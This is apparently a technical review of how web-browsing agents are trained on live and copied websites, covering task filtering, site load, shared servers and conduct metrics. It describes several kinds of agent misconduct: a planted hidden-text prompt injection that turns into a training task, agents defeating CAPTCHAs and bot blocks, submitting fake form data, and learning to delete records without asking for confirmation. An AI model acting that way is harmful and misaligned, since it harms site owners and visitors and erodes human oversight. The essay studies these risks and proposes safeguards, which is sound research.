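Reading a sample of the proposals would provide that measurement. If a reviewer reads *n* random tasks and finds no violations, the highest violation rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is given by

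(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For 300 clean tasks, *p* is about 1%. A reviewer could read that many in less than a day, and the sample would reliably expose a rule that the proposer often ignores. If 2% of tasks broke the rule, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.2%. But in PAE's pool of 100,000 tasks, a rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 violations. To lower the limit to ten violations, the reviewer would have to find 30,000 clean tasks in a row, which would take more than a month at 812 a day. Sampling is therefore useful for testing a prompt, but it is a poor way to catch rare, serious violations.

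Fixed templates give the designer much firmer control. If there is a template for "add [product] to the basket" but none for buying, the software cannot generate a task that involves buying, whatever product it fills in. But templates limit the variety of tasks, and Zhou and colleagues built PAE because a small set of templates does not cover what users want. Someone also has to write the templates for each kind of site, which is realistic for five websites but not for InSTA's 150,000.

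An allowlist of functions falls between templates and free proposals. *WebFactory* (2026) generates tasks from a machine-readable description of each site, which lists the pages, the permitted moves between them and common sequences such as browsing, opening a product and adding it to the cart. Some tasks are questions with known answers, and others change something on the site, such as adding a particular iPhone to the cart. Because the description covers the whole site, the generator can avoid nonexistent pages and impossible actions. A designer could also limit harm by leaving the payment step out of the description. The description can be complete because *WebFactory*'s sites are fully observable to the researchers. For a live shop, somebody would have to work out what each button does and keep the allowlist up to date.

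An allowlist of websites is easier to maintain but much cruder. Allowing a shopping site permits both product searches and false reviews, so the allowlist also needs a rule about actions.

For live sites, the best of these options is probably a prompt that names the forbidden actions and has been tested on a few hundred proposals. It takes little work and applies to sites the designer has never seen. Templates or an allowlist are better suited to private copies, where agents can practise purchases and deletions. To bring such practice closer to real websites, Trabucco and colleagues suggest that site owners publish a file stating which pages agents may use and how often. Owners could also offer a "playground", a replica of the site's main functions with simulated data. An agent could then practise buying from a shop without placing a real order, but the shop would have to build and maintain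 the replica.

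## Filtering harmful proposals and testing the filter

Some websites are unsuitable for practice whatever the task. PAE could avoid them by using 13 well-known sites, but a million sites are too many to check by hand. In InSTA, the proposer therefore also decides whether to use each site, and Trabucco and colleagues tested how well it does this.

### From a million websites to 150,000 tasks

Trabucco and colleagues started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that covers more than 300 million hosts. They ranked the hosts by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are, and took the top million. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then received each domain name with the rules and some examples, but no page content. For each site, it replied with either a task or "N/A" to reject the site. Processing all one million sites took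 14 hours on 16 GPUs.

Llama rejected 85% of the sites, which left about 150,000 with one task each. A Llama-based agent attempted the tasks on the live sites, with a limit of ten actions. Llama also estimated the probability that each attempt had succeeded, based on the task, the agent's actions and the text of the last page. Its judgments matched human labels 81.7% of the time, and 93.1% of the time when it was completely confident.

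The judge rated success as certain on 16.7% of the tasks, or about 25,000. Trabucco and colleagues then discarded attempts with fewer than three actions, attempts where the site blocked the agent or returned an error, and attempts that the judge did not also rate as certainly on the right track. That left 7,463 demonstrations, fewer than one for every hundred initial sites.

These demonstrations helped most when human data were scarce. On Mind2Web, a test built from human demonstrations, an agent trained on 32 human actions chose the right step 89.5% more often when its training also included InSTA's data. With 256 human actions, the improvement was 12.1%.

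The updated version of the paper uses stronger models and reports much better agents. According to *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, a summary of that version, Qwen3-235B judged 10,500 attempts to be certain successes. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model, completed 11.5% of 3,000 held-out tasks before training on these attempts and about 56% afterwards. *InSTA* reports 56.9% for the best agent, which is higher than Qwen3-235B's own score. Qwen3-235B graded both the training data and this test, which could have inflated the result. The gain from training was also large under three other judging models, but how the small model compared with larger ones depended on the judge.

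### The test on 100 domains

To test the filter, Trabucco and colleagues picked 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable domains by hand and counted "N/A" as a rejection. They report accuracy, precision and recall, from which the counts can be calculated. Llama's recall was 1.00, so it rejected all 50 unsuitable domains. Its precision was 0.77, meaning that 77% of the domains it rejected were unsuitable, so it rejected 65 domains, including 15 suitable ones.

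| | Unsuitable domains admitted | Suitable domains rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 97% |
| One person | 8 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 75% |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 97%, but that is Gemini's score, and Llama selected the 150,000 sites. Accuracy is also not the best measure here, because it counts all errors equally. Wrongly rejecting a site loses one practice task, while wrongly accepting one sends an agent to a site it should not visit, so Llama's 15 errors may matter less than Gemini's three.

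The comparison with people is weak because the human baseline was a single participant, who saw the same prompt as the models and was not allowed to open the sites. The models were clearly better than this participant at recognising unsuitable sites by name, but a real reviewer would open the sites.

It is also unclear how many of the unsuitable sites in the test were harmful. "Unsuitable" covers adult and dangerous content, sites that require an account, and technical addresses that visitors are not meant to open. Both of the prompt's examples of domains to skip are technical addresses. Trabucco and colleagues published the unsuitable domains only with their code, to keep harmful content out of the paper, and their results do not separate the kinds. If 20 of the 50 were harmful, for example, a perfect score on those 20 would still be compatible with missing up to 14% of harmful sites.

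### What the result means for a million sites

Even for unsuitable sites as a whole, 50 is a small number. By the same formula as for a clean sample of proposals, no misses in 50 still allow a miss rate *m* of up to about 5.8%. To apply this to the full run, let *u* be the share of the million sites that are unsuitable and *f* the share of suitable sites that Llama wrongly rejects. Then

share rejected = *u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*f*

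The share rejected was 0.85, and the test puts *f* at 15 in 50, or 0.30. This gives

*u* = (0.85 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − *m* − 0.30)

and the number of unsuitable sites that Llama admitted is *u* × *m* × 1,000,000.

| Miss rate | Unsuitable sites among the million | Unsuitable sites admitted | Suitable sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 786,000 | 0 | 64,000 |
| 0.1% | 787,000 | 800 | 64,000 |
| 1% | 797,000 | 8,000 | 61,000 |
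| 5.8% | 857,000 | 50,000 | 43,000 |

So the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 50,000 unsuitable sites among the 150,000. Most of the million sites seem to be unsuitable, so even a low miss rate would let many through. If Llama missed none, Gemini's miss rate of one in 50 would correspond to about 16,000 unsuitable sites in a full run.

The figure of 50,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it would be easy to check. If a third of the admitted sites were unsuitable, a person who opened 20 at random would have only a 0.03% chance of finding no unsuitable ones. If a random sample of 300 contained none, the limit would fall to about 1,500 sites. Checking such a sample takes a day or two and gives better evidence than a hand-picked test. InSTA's feasibility test can't serve this purpose, because Trabucco and colleagues chose its 100 websites for being safe.

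The calculation also assumes that the 50 unsuitable domains resemble the unsuitable sites among the million. Trabucco and colleagues included both popular and lesser-known sites, but a hand-picked set may be too easy. A gambling site with "casino" in its name is easier to recognise than one with a made-up brand name. Domains also change owners, and a model given only the domain name cannot detect that a former charity's address now leads to a casino. The real miss rate could therefore be above 5.8% for harmful sites, though it could be far lower for technical addresses, since many of them start with something like "api".

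### What over-rejection removes

If Llama accepted no unsuitable sites, it rejected about 64,000 of 214,000 suitable ones. This estimate is also uncertain, because 15 errors in 50 are compatible with a false-alarm rate between about 18% and 45%, or between 33,000 and 120,000 suitable sites rejected.

The loss has little effect on the amount of training data, because only a small fraction of the admitted sites yielded a demonstration and Common Crawl has hundreds of millions of other hosts.

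Which sites are missing matters more. The model is instructed to skip a site when it is unsure, so it probably rejects unfamiliar sites more often than famous ones. Some subjects may also look suspicious from a name alone. The 50 suitable domains included a breast cancer charity, which a crude filter could mistake for an adult site, though Trabucco and colleagues do not report which 15 Llama rejected. If a filter removes many sites about sexual health, addiction or medicines, the agent will get little practice on pages where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

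"N/A" can mean that a site is harmful, needs an account, is a technical address or is unknown to the model. If the model also had to give the reason, a designer could count each kind and send only the unknown sites to a stronger model or to one that opens the page. The designer could also test the filter separately on harmful sites, since people probably care most about that result.

### Suitable sites can still get harmful tasks

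Even a perfect site filter would not stop someone from using an ordinary site for a harmful purpose, or an agent from doing harm while carrying out a task that sounds innocent.

| What is harmful | Example | When a check could detect it | Covered by InSTA's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site | A shop that sells stolen card numbers | Before anyone proposes a task | Yes |
| The task | Find a particular nurse's home address in an online directory | Before the attempt | No |
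| The agent's conduct | Find out which seats are free on Friday, which the agent does by reserving some | During the attempt | No |

A read-only rule can let harmful tasks through. Looking up the nurse's address changes nothing on the directory and needs no account, so the task satisfies InSTA's rules, but it could help a stalker. *SafeArena* (Tur, 2025) tests agents on requests for misinformation, harassment and other harms that also don't require a harmful website.

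The seat task would pass any reasonable check of its wording. But some ticket sites hold seats for several minutes once a visitor selects them, so an agent that clicks through the seating plan can keep real customers from buying. Whether this happens depends on the site and the agent's choices, and the task describes neither.

Most proposed tasks are probably harmless, whereas most of the million sites that InSTA filtered were unsuitable. Suppose that one in 1,000 of InSTA's 150,000 tasks is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly rejecting 5% of the rest. It would remove 135 harmful tasks and about 7,500 harmless ones, and 15 harmful tasks would remain. Only about 2% of its rejections would be correct, but the filter would still be worth having because it would remove most of the harmful tasks and only about 5% of the pool. A person could read the rejected tasks in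 about nine days and restore the harmless ones, so that the filter wouldn't remove every task on a subject.

### What later systems check

Fara-7B is a small web agent from Microsoft. Awadallah and colleagues use four criteria to select the tasks written for it from specific web addresses, and none of the four concerns harm. The tasks must be possible without logging in or paying for access, fully specified, useful, and automatically checkable. These criteria do remove some risky proposals, such as investing in cryptocurrency or applying for a credit card, but they list these as tasks the agent could not do or the evaluator could not check. A harmful task that is easy to do and check would pass unless the model that ranks the candidates rates it as not useful.

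Fara-7B deals with harmful tasks mainly by training the agent to refuse them. One model receives screenshots from earlier attempts and writes harmful tasks that fit the pages shown. Other models start from existing collections of harmful requests and produce similar ones. The agent learns to decline these tasks without anyone having to carry them out. This makes harmful proposals useful for training, whereas a filter that only deletes them protects the websites during practice but gives the agent no example of what to do when a user makes the same request. In WebRL, a refusal would count as a failure.

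Refusal training, like a filter, can lead to harmless tasks being rejected. If every training task about a pharmacy's website is harmful, the agent may learn to refuse anything to do with pharmacies. Pairing each harmful task with a harmless one for the same page would make the distinction clearer.

Awadallah and colleagues guard against harmful conduct with critical points, their term for moments when the agent is about to use personal information in a transaction, contact someone on the user's behalf, or do something hard to reverse. A supervising model checks for these at every step, and its decision to stop overrides everything else. This check could catch an agent that is about to reserve seats, provided the supervising model correctly predicts what the next click will do.

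Awadallah and colleagues write that their system never crosses a critical point, but they also describe an optional simulated user, a model that can give approval or personal details at a critical point so that the attempt can continue. They used simulated follow-ups for only a small fraction of the training data. Still, a simulated user's approval does not protect the business that the action affects. They acknowledge that stopping also has a drawback, because Fara-7B has no training data for what comes after critical points and may behave unexpectedly there.

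Other developers now reuse InSTA's tasks, and any mistakes by its filter can come with them. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) combined ten existing task sets into 292,092 training tasks. About 98% of the original tasks came from InSTA (146,441) and PAE (128,499). The collection therefore mixes tasks written under a rule against changing websites with tasks written without one. Other developers have good reason to use it, because an agent that practised on it improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had never visited.

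To prepare WebGym's tasks, GPT-4o identified the website where necessary, wrote success criteria, and split complex tasks into simpler ones by keeping only some groups of criteria. None of these steps checks for harm, and the splitting could remove a safeguard. Suppose a task is to fill in a contact form with a name, an email address and a message, and to stop before sending it. The three entries could form one group of criteria and the instruction to stop another. WebGym's procedure would then create a new task from the first group alone, without the instruction to stop. A harm filter would have to check the new tasks as well as the originals.

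Yang and colleagues selected OpenWebRL's roughly 2,200 tasks from WebGym's collection. Their quality filters removed the split tasks and those on little-known websites. This probably also removed many unsuitable sites, since obscure sites are harder to judge by name.

One person reading 812 tasks a day could get through all 2,200 in less than three days. OpenWebRL's results suggest that a few thousand well-chosen tasks can be enough, so a designer could use software to filter a huge pool for quality and then have a person check every task that remains. That would catch most harmful tasks, including rare ones that a random sample would miss, but not harmful conduct by the agent.

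### When page text changes the task

InSTA's proposer is given only a site's domain name, so the site's text cannot influence the tasks it proposes. Newer methods lack this advantage. BrowserForge's proposer reads the live page, and agents revised Explorer's tasks and most of Fara-7B's while browsing. In these systems, a site's owner and anyone who can post a comment there have some influence over what the agent practises.

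This influence can occur without bad intentions. Websites constantly ask visitors to subscribe, buy, share and leave reviews, and these requests can shape the tasks a model proposes. That may be how Explorer's search for deals turned into a router purchase.

An attacker could use prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for an instruction or a trustworthy fact. For example, a shop's page might include the sentence "Most visitors come here to post a five-star review" in white letters on a white background. When an agent is working on a user's request, the planted goal conflicts with that request, so a competent evaluator should fail an agent that pursues it. But if the text misleads the proposer, the planted goal becomes the task. The evaluator then returns a 1 when the agent posts the review, and training makes the agent better at posting similar reviews.

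Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often a sentence planted in a page changes the tasks a proposer suggests. A developer could measure this by giving the proposer two copies of the same pages, one with the planted sentence and one without, and comparing the tasks.

Some software that scans web pages for planted instructions misses most of them. In *browsesafe bench*, a collection of web pages with and without such instructions, the larger of two small PromptGuard-2 detectors was right 98.3% of the time when it flagged a page, but it flagged only 22.1% of the pages that contained planted instructions.

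A harm filter that reads only the domain name and the final task description offers some protection against text planted on a web page, because that text can reach the filter only through the wording of the task. "Post a five-star review of this shop" looks just as suspicious whether the idea came from the proposer or from hidden text. But the filter also misses useful context. For example, "select two seats for Friday" doesn't show whether the site will hold those seats, so designers still need safeguards that work while the agent is acting.

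## Running the tasks without disturbing shared systems

An agent practicing on a live website can affect the site's owner and visitors even when every task is harmless. The site logs each visit, uses computing power to serve each page and stores whatever visitors submit, whether they are people or agents.

### What agents leave behind

Shops use analytics software to count visits and find out which products people look at. Trabucco and colleagues warn that agents can distort these statistics and the pricing and product decisions based on them. Suppose a small shop gets 1,000 visits a day and 30 end in a purchase, a rate of 3%. If agents add 315 visits and buy nothing, the rate falls to about 2.3%. The owner might blame a recent price rise and reverse it.

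Agents also take up server capacity, which can slow a site down for other users. Training software can make this worse by retrying failed steps. OpenWebRL, by Yang and colleagues, retries loading a site's first page several times and later browser steps up to twice. This gets training past brief faults, but if the site is failing because it is overloaded, the retries add to the overload.

Posts, reviews, enquiries and new accounts stay on a site until someone removes them. Reinforcement learning multiplies them because it needs several attempts at each task. OpenWebRL used 54,000 attempts at about 2,200 tasks, or roughly 25 per task. If one of those tasks involved sending a question through a hotel's contact form, the staff could receive about 25 fake enquiries. None of the filters that Yang and colleagues used to choose their tasks checked whether a task would change anything on the site.

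### How much traffic practice creates

InSTA's agents attempted one task per website, with at most ten actions. Trabucco and colleagues put the average visit at about 30 seconds, so the agents spent little time on any one site, though visiting 150,000 sites took about 1,250 hours in total. Training used recordings of these visits and created no further traffic.

PAE's practice was far more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues collected 4,096 attempts per training round on 13 live sites, with up to ten steps per attempt, for a maximum of 40,960 actions per round. If the tasks were evenly spread, each site would receive about 315 visits and at most about 3,150 actions. The traffic was probably uneven, because the agent had a special action for jumping to Google's home page, so tasks that began on other sites could add to Google's share.

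| | InSTA | PAE | OpenWebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on live sites | 150,000 in total | 4,096 per round | About 54,000 in total |
| Limit per attempt | 10 actions | 10 steps | 15 steps, later 30 |
| Visits to one site | 1 | About 315 per round | About 25 for each of its tasks |

These numbers matter much more for small sites than for large ones. PAE practised on sites such as Amazon, GitHub and BBC News, where nobody would notice 315 extra visits. The same loop would be a nuisance for a village museum's website. OpenWebRL's filter against little-known websites also kept most of its traffic on sites that could handle it.

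A cap on visits in one project doesn't limit the total across all projects. Because later developers reuse InSTA's tasks, a site that its agents visited once could get 25 visits per task from the next team, and another 25 per task each time someone repeats the experiment.

Not every developer can adopt InSTA's limit of one attempt per site. OpenWebRL's training method, for example, needs five attempts at the same task so that it can compare them. The software discards every task on which all five attempts get the same reward, so those attempts put load on websites without changing the policy. Each round trained on 48 tasks with five attempts each, which makes 33,600 attempts over 140 rounds. The software therefore seems to have discarded about 20,000 of the 54,000 attempts, or about 32,000 if the 54,000 covers only the first 90 rounds.

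Developers can reduce traffic by training more on each attempt, up to a point. Yang and colleagues got the best results when they trained on each batch of attempts twice. With one pass the policy learned more slowly, and with three its test score peaked early and then declined.

The training method matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy on live sites by imitating only its successful attempts, as PAE does, its success rate eventually dropped below 30%. With their own method, it rose above 50%. They had a stake in the comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that PAE could have taught its agent more with the same number of visits.

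### When agents share one server

Practice on a self-hosted copy of a site harms no outsiders, but the agents can still disturb each other. WebAgent-R1 (Wei and colleagues), which trains on copies of the WebArena sites, opens several browsers at the same starting page and has the policy attempt the same task in each. Each browser has its own cookies, the small files that record, for example, whether a visitor has logged in, but orders and posts are stored on the server. In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise WebAgent-R1 for letting several agents use the same server, because this can lead to interference and unstable training.

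Suppose five agents share a shop's server and each has the task "cancel the largest pending order". The first cancels an order for $900. The largest pending order is now $750, so the second agent cancels that one. The other three fail to navigate the menus and cancel nothing. At the end, a program confirms that the $900 order is cancelled and gives all five attempts a score of 1.

If each agent had worked on its own copy and only one had succeeded, the average reward would have been 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The successful attempt would have had an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5. On the shared server, all five rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The shop has also lost an order that was cancelled by mistake.

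Tasks can also interfere when they run one after another. Wei and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first task is to log out of an account and whose second is to edit that account's profile, which it can't do until it logs in again. They therefore argue for training on the policy's own latest attempts, so that it learns to deal with such changes. This interference is also a reason to reset the site between tasks, unless the designer wants the agent to practise recovering from an earlier task's changes.

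It is hard to tell how much interference harmed WebAgent-R1. Its larger policy improved from 20.6% after imitation to 44.8% after reinforcement learning, so interference did not prevent learning. Interference might explain why the smaller policy's score on the forum fell from 42.1% to 26.3%, but that is a difference of only about three tasks. The larger policy also got worse at the map tasks, which change nothing on the server, so something else must have caused that drop.

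Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the two WebArena sites that did not support parallel practice, the code-hosting site and the content management system. Much of the work on both sites consists of changing shared records, so PAE's agent got no practice at it.

WEBSERV instead gives every attempt its own copy of the server. With Docker, the usual software for packaging such sites, each copy of the WebArena shop needs 6.78 GiB of storage and about nine seconds to start, so 200 copies would need more than 1.3 TiB. WEBSERV uses copy-on-write, in which all copies read from the same stored original and only the blocks of data that a copy changes are duplicated. Each copy then needs 28 MiB of storage and starts in 1.8 seconds, and 200 copies need about 5.5 GiB on top of the original. Each copy uses 1.74 GiB of memory, slightly more than with Docker, but Lu and colleagues still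 ran more than 200 copies on one large machine.

To reset the shop, the software deletes the used copy and makes a new one. It can also clone a running copy, so an agent can try several ways of continuing from the same point.

Lu and colleagues tested WEBSERV on the shop and the two sites that PAE dropped, because tasks there change the server's data. Each training step collected 200 attempts of about 11 turns each and took about 12 minutes, or about three turns per second. That load could strain a small live site, but here it fell only on the researchers' own machines.

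The policies gained little from this practice. After they had learned to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 54.1% to 57.3% and the 30-billion-parameter policy's from 58.2% to 61.8%, a gain of about four of the 110 test tasks in each case. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the training on a shared server, so their results show that separate copies are practical, but not that agents learn more on them. Still, a builder who wants agents to practise cancelling orders or deleting projects no longer has a good reason to make them share a server.

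### Read-only tasks and agents with full control

InSTA's rule against changing websites applies to the proposer, but the agent that carries out the task can use the entire API of Playwright, a Microsoft library for controlling a browser. It can click any button and fill in and submit any form. The safeguards that Trabucco and colleagues describe for this stage limit how much the agent does but don't restrict which actions it may take.

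An agent working on the task "find the museum's opening hours" opens the home page and sees a pop-up offering a 10% discount in exchange for an email address. A person would look for the small cross in the corner. The agent may type a made-up address and press "Continue", because that also closes the pop-up. It then reads the opening hours and gets full marks. The museum now has a false subscriber, and if the address belongs to someone, that person will get emails they didn't ask for.

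A proposer cannot prevent this, because newsletters are not part of the task. An evaluator that compares the final answer with the request won't detect it either. But Trabucco and colleagues release records of their agents' actions, so other researchers could search the records for submitted forms and estimate how often read-only tasks lead to changes.

### Limits during the attempt

Capping the number of actions is the simplest safeguard. It limits load, but an agent can still do harm well within the limit, since publishing a review may take only five or six clicks. A cap on steps can also allow more actions than a cap of the same size on actions. OpenWebRL caps steps, and its agent may take several actions in each one. In one recorded search for a dentist, the agent took six browser actions in four steps. In the first step alone, it clicked on the search box, typed a word and pressed Enter.

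A low cap also costs skill. Yang and colleagues trained versions of their agent with different limits:

| Steps allowed in training | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 15, then 30 | 67.0% | 64.0% |

DeepShop is a test of 150 shopping tasks on live sites. On both tests, most of the gain came from going from 10 to 15 steps, and practice with up to 30 steps added two points or less. A developer who wants to limit traffic could therefore stop at 15 steps and lose little.

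Rate limits spread the same actions over a longer time. OpenWebRL ran 80 to 100 browsers at once. If all of them used one site and each acted every ten seconds, the site would receive eight to ten actions per second. A limit of one action per second per site would make most of the browsers wait. This protects the server, but a shop's analytics would still include every visit, and the shop would still receive any false enquiries. Yang and colleagues write that they limited the rate of interactions, but they don't give the limit, so a site owner can't judge whether it was low enough.

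Another option is a throwaway account that a developer creates only for practice, which keeps the agent away from a real person's messages, saved cards and past orders. It does little to protect anyone else, since a false review misleads customers whichever account it comes from. It can even increase the risk by letting agents post and buy, which many currently can't do because they have no account. Throwaway accounts therefore make most sense on private copies of sites, or on live sites whose owners have agreed to the practice.

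Blocking certain types of action is imprecise because actions of the same type can have different consequences. OpenWebRL's agent has 13 tools, including clicking, typing, pressing keys and opening an address. It uses the same click tool to open a recipe and to publish a review. Removing the typing tool would prevent the agent from writing reviews, but it would also prevent it from searching.

For read-only practice on live sites, blocking network requests would prevent many more changes than an instruction to the proposer can. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits a form with a POST request, so software that refuses POST requests would stop most reviews, sign-ups and orders, whatever the agent clicked. WEBSERV already monitors a page's requests to work out when the page has finished loading, and a similar mechanism could refuse them. The block would make some harmless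 tasks impossible, because some sites use POST for ordinary searches. It would also miss changes that sites make in response to GET requests, for example when someone follows an "unsubscribe" link.

Fara-7B's critical points work differently. A supervising model stops the agent just before a consequential step, so the agent can practise everything up to that step, but this depends on the supervising model's accuracy. If one in 20 of 54,000 attempts reached a critical point and the supervising model missed 1% of those points, the agent would take 27 actions it should not.

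Whether an action is reversible also depends on for whom. A booking page may offer free cancellation, but if the hotel turns away a guest before the agent cancels, the cancellation does not bring that guest back. A supervising model that sees only the booking page cannot know whether this has happened, so it should probably treat every booking as irreversible.

Resetting a system undoes an agent's mistakes only if the researchers control that system. PAE's published algorithm resets the environment before each attempt, but on a live site this can only mean reopening the starting page.

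Running an agent in a virtual machine or other sandbox doesn't protect live websites, because the agent's clicks still reach the real server. Yang and colleagues ran each attempt in a separate sandbox with its own browser so that crashes, old cookies and side effects from one attempt could not affect the next. For tasks on local files, such as editing a spreadsheet, a virtual machine without internet access does contain the damage.

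### The case for live websites

OpenWebRL makes the strongest recent argument for training on live sites despite these problems. Yang and colleagues point out that live pages change, load slowly, redirect visitors and show pop-ups, and that a fixed set of recordings captures only a small part of this. An agent will be poor at closing cookie banners if it has never encountered one in training.

OpenWebRL's agent learned from only 412 recorded trajectories before it practised on live sites, and it scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 64.0% on DeepShop. MolmoWeb-8B, an open agent twice its size, learned from about 278,000 recorded trajectories and scored 35.3% and 42.3%, even though it was allowed 100 steps per test task and OpenWebRL's agent only 30.

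But this comparison is between live practice and imitation. Yang and colleagues did not train the same agent on private copies, so their results don't show how much of the gain required real websites. NNetNav comes closer because it compared training data from copies and from live sites. The live-site data gave better results, but that agent learned by imitation.

Live practice is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at Online-Mind2Web and found that 51 failed because of access or environment problems, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated visitors) or pages that did not load. Another 27 failed because of poor reasoning or missing knowledge, and 13 because the agent misread the page or clicked the wrong thing. The agent therefore learns little about how to do the task from many of its failures on live sites.

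A third option is to replace the website with a learned simulator, a language model that takes the current page and the agent's action and predicts the next page. WebEvolver and WebSynthesis, two systems from 2025, use such simulators to produce training data. The agent can practice the same purchase repeatedly without placing a real order, and it can return to any earlier page.

However, the simulator may be wrong in ways that affect what the agent learns. If it usually predicts a confirmation page after a click on "Pay", the agent will not learn what to do when a shop rejects the card or adds an unwanted subscription. The simulator also has to learn from real pages, so somebody still has to visit websites and record them, although the recordings can be reused for many rounds of practice.

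| Where the agent practises | Who can be affected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live site | The owner and other visitors | Nobody can undo a change for certain |
| Shared copy | Other agents in training | One attempt can spoil another |
| Separate copy for each attempt | Nobody outside the project | Somebody has to build each site |
| Virtual machine without internet access | Nobody outside the project | No practice on real online services |
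| Learned simulator | Nobody, once the recordings exist | Predicted pages may be wrong |

Using both live sites and copies is probably best for most developers. Agents can practise searching and comparing on large live sites, with form submissions blocked and a low limit on visits. They can practise buying, posting and deleting on separate copies, which WEBSERV runs with few enough resources that each can be discarded after one use. However, only a few sites have good copies. An agent that learns to cancel an order in WebArena's shop might still fail on a real shop's cancellation page, and nobody seems to have measured how well such skills transfer to real sites.

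### What site owners can do

Many site owners use blocks, CAPTCHAs and terms of use to keep out automated visitors. OpenWebRL treats blocks mainly as technical faults. When a site repeatedly fails to open, the software can add it to a blacklist so that later training avoids sites that are unreachable or hostile to automation. This also spares some owners who don't want automated visitors. But the blacklist is based on network errors at the start of an attempt, so it may miss a site that loads normally and shows a CAPTCHA later.

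For their main test results, Yang and colleagues followed earlier work in using a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and makes blocking less likely. These scores therefore depend partly on getting past barriers that site owners had put up. They also report a success rate without the service, excluding tasks where a site blocked the agent. That figure is fairer to site owners, and other researchers can reproduce it without paying for the service.

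Training can also reward an agent for getting around a block. Suppose a site shows a CAPTCHA in all five attempts at a task, and the agent gets around it and completes the task in only one. That attempt gets an advantage of +2, and the four in which the agent gave up get −0.5. The reward is the same whether the agent finds the information on another website, which is usually fine, or defeats the CAPTCHA, which the site's owner would object to.

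Indirect evidence suggests that the policy came to pay more attention to blocks. Yang and colleagues searched its written reasoning for phrases such as "access denied" and "verification required", and found that the share of steps containing them rose from 14.2% to 23.7% during training. The search doesn't show whether the agent then gave up, went elsewhere or tried to get through, so the change may be harmless. A designer could remove the doubt by rewarding the agent for stopping and reporting the block.

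Yang and colleagues acknowledge that agents like theirs make it easier to violate terms of service, evade bot detection and create false accounts, and that training on live sites puts load on other people's servers. They encourage users to follow websites' terms and applicable laws, and to restrict which sites the model may visit or have a person confirm its actions.

Lu and colleagues were stricter in their own research. They ran no large-scale experiments on live commercial sites because their company's legal constraints, based on those sites' terms of service, did not allow it. Several of them work at Amazon. Amazon researchers also took part in PAE and InSTA, which both used live sites, so researchers at the same company have not all followed the same rule.

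A block is a crude instrument for an owner who would accept some agents under some conditions. The file that Trabucco and colleagues suggest for such owners, agents.txt, is modelled on robots.txt, in which owners list the pages that search engines' crawlers should leave alone. An owner could use it to refuse agents entirely or to set:

- how fast an agent may act, and how many actions it may take in all
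- which pages it may visit
- which parts of a page it may read, with tags that hide the rest
- where to find a practice area

A museum might let agents read its opening hours and exhibition pages, limit each visit to ten actions, and keep them out of the ticket shop. It could direct agents that need to practise booking to a replica with fake tickets, which would also keep their visits out of the main site's statistics.

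As with robots.txt, nothing forces a developer's software to read the file or obey it. The proposal also doesn't specify what an agent should do on a site without the file. Most small sites would probably never write one, so if agents took a missing file as permission, the owners of those sites would be as exposed as they are now. Taking it as a refusal would protect them but prevent agents from practicing on most of the web.

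A site owner who sets a limit also needs to know who is visiting. If the limit is ten actions and five development teams each send an agent, the site can receive 50 actions even though every team follows the rule. The owner could limit the total for all agents, but only if the agents identify themselves, and companies that run browser services designed to avoid blocking have a strong incentive to keep agents unidentified.

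## Checking what practice has done to the agent's conduct

A higher success rate means the agent completes more tasks, however it behaves along the way. Suppose a policy attempts four times to delete a duplicate customer record. Twice it deletes the record at once, and twice it stops to ask whether it has the right record, gets no answer and never finishes. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The attempts that skipped the question get an advantage of +1, and the attempts that asked get −1. Training then makes the policy less likely to ask, and its success rate goes up.

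A more accurate evaluator would not help. WebRL's reward model agreed with checking programs about 80% of the time, but a model that always agreed with them would still give these four attempts the same marks.

### Completing tasks within the rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) scores task completion and conduct separately. It has 375 tasks on private installations of three business applications: a code-hosting site, a shop's administration pages and a customer database. The tasks carry 3,057 rules in total, such as asking before deleting a record or not inventing a missing phone number. The agent receives the rules with every view of the page, so it can't break them out of ignorance.

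Their main measure is completion under policy (CuP). If *C* is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and *V* is the number of rules broken during it, then

CuP = average over all tasks of ( *C* if *V* = 0, otherwise 0 )

Here is an invented example with ten tasks:

| Outcome | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 4 | 4 |
| Completed, a rule broken | 1 | 4 |
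| Failed, no rule broken | 4 | 1 |
| Failed, a rule broken | 1 | 1 |
| **Completion rate** | 50% | 80% |
| **CuP** | 40% | 40% |

The completion rate rises by 30 points, but every additional completion breaks a rule. CuP scores both a harmless failure and a harmful completion as zero, so it does not fall. An assessor should therefore also count violations across all attempts. In this example, that count rises from two to five.

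Levy and colleagues tested three agents, which on average completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation (CuP) fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on those with the most rules, although the overall completion rate barely changed.

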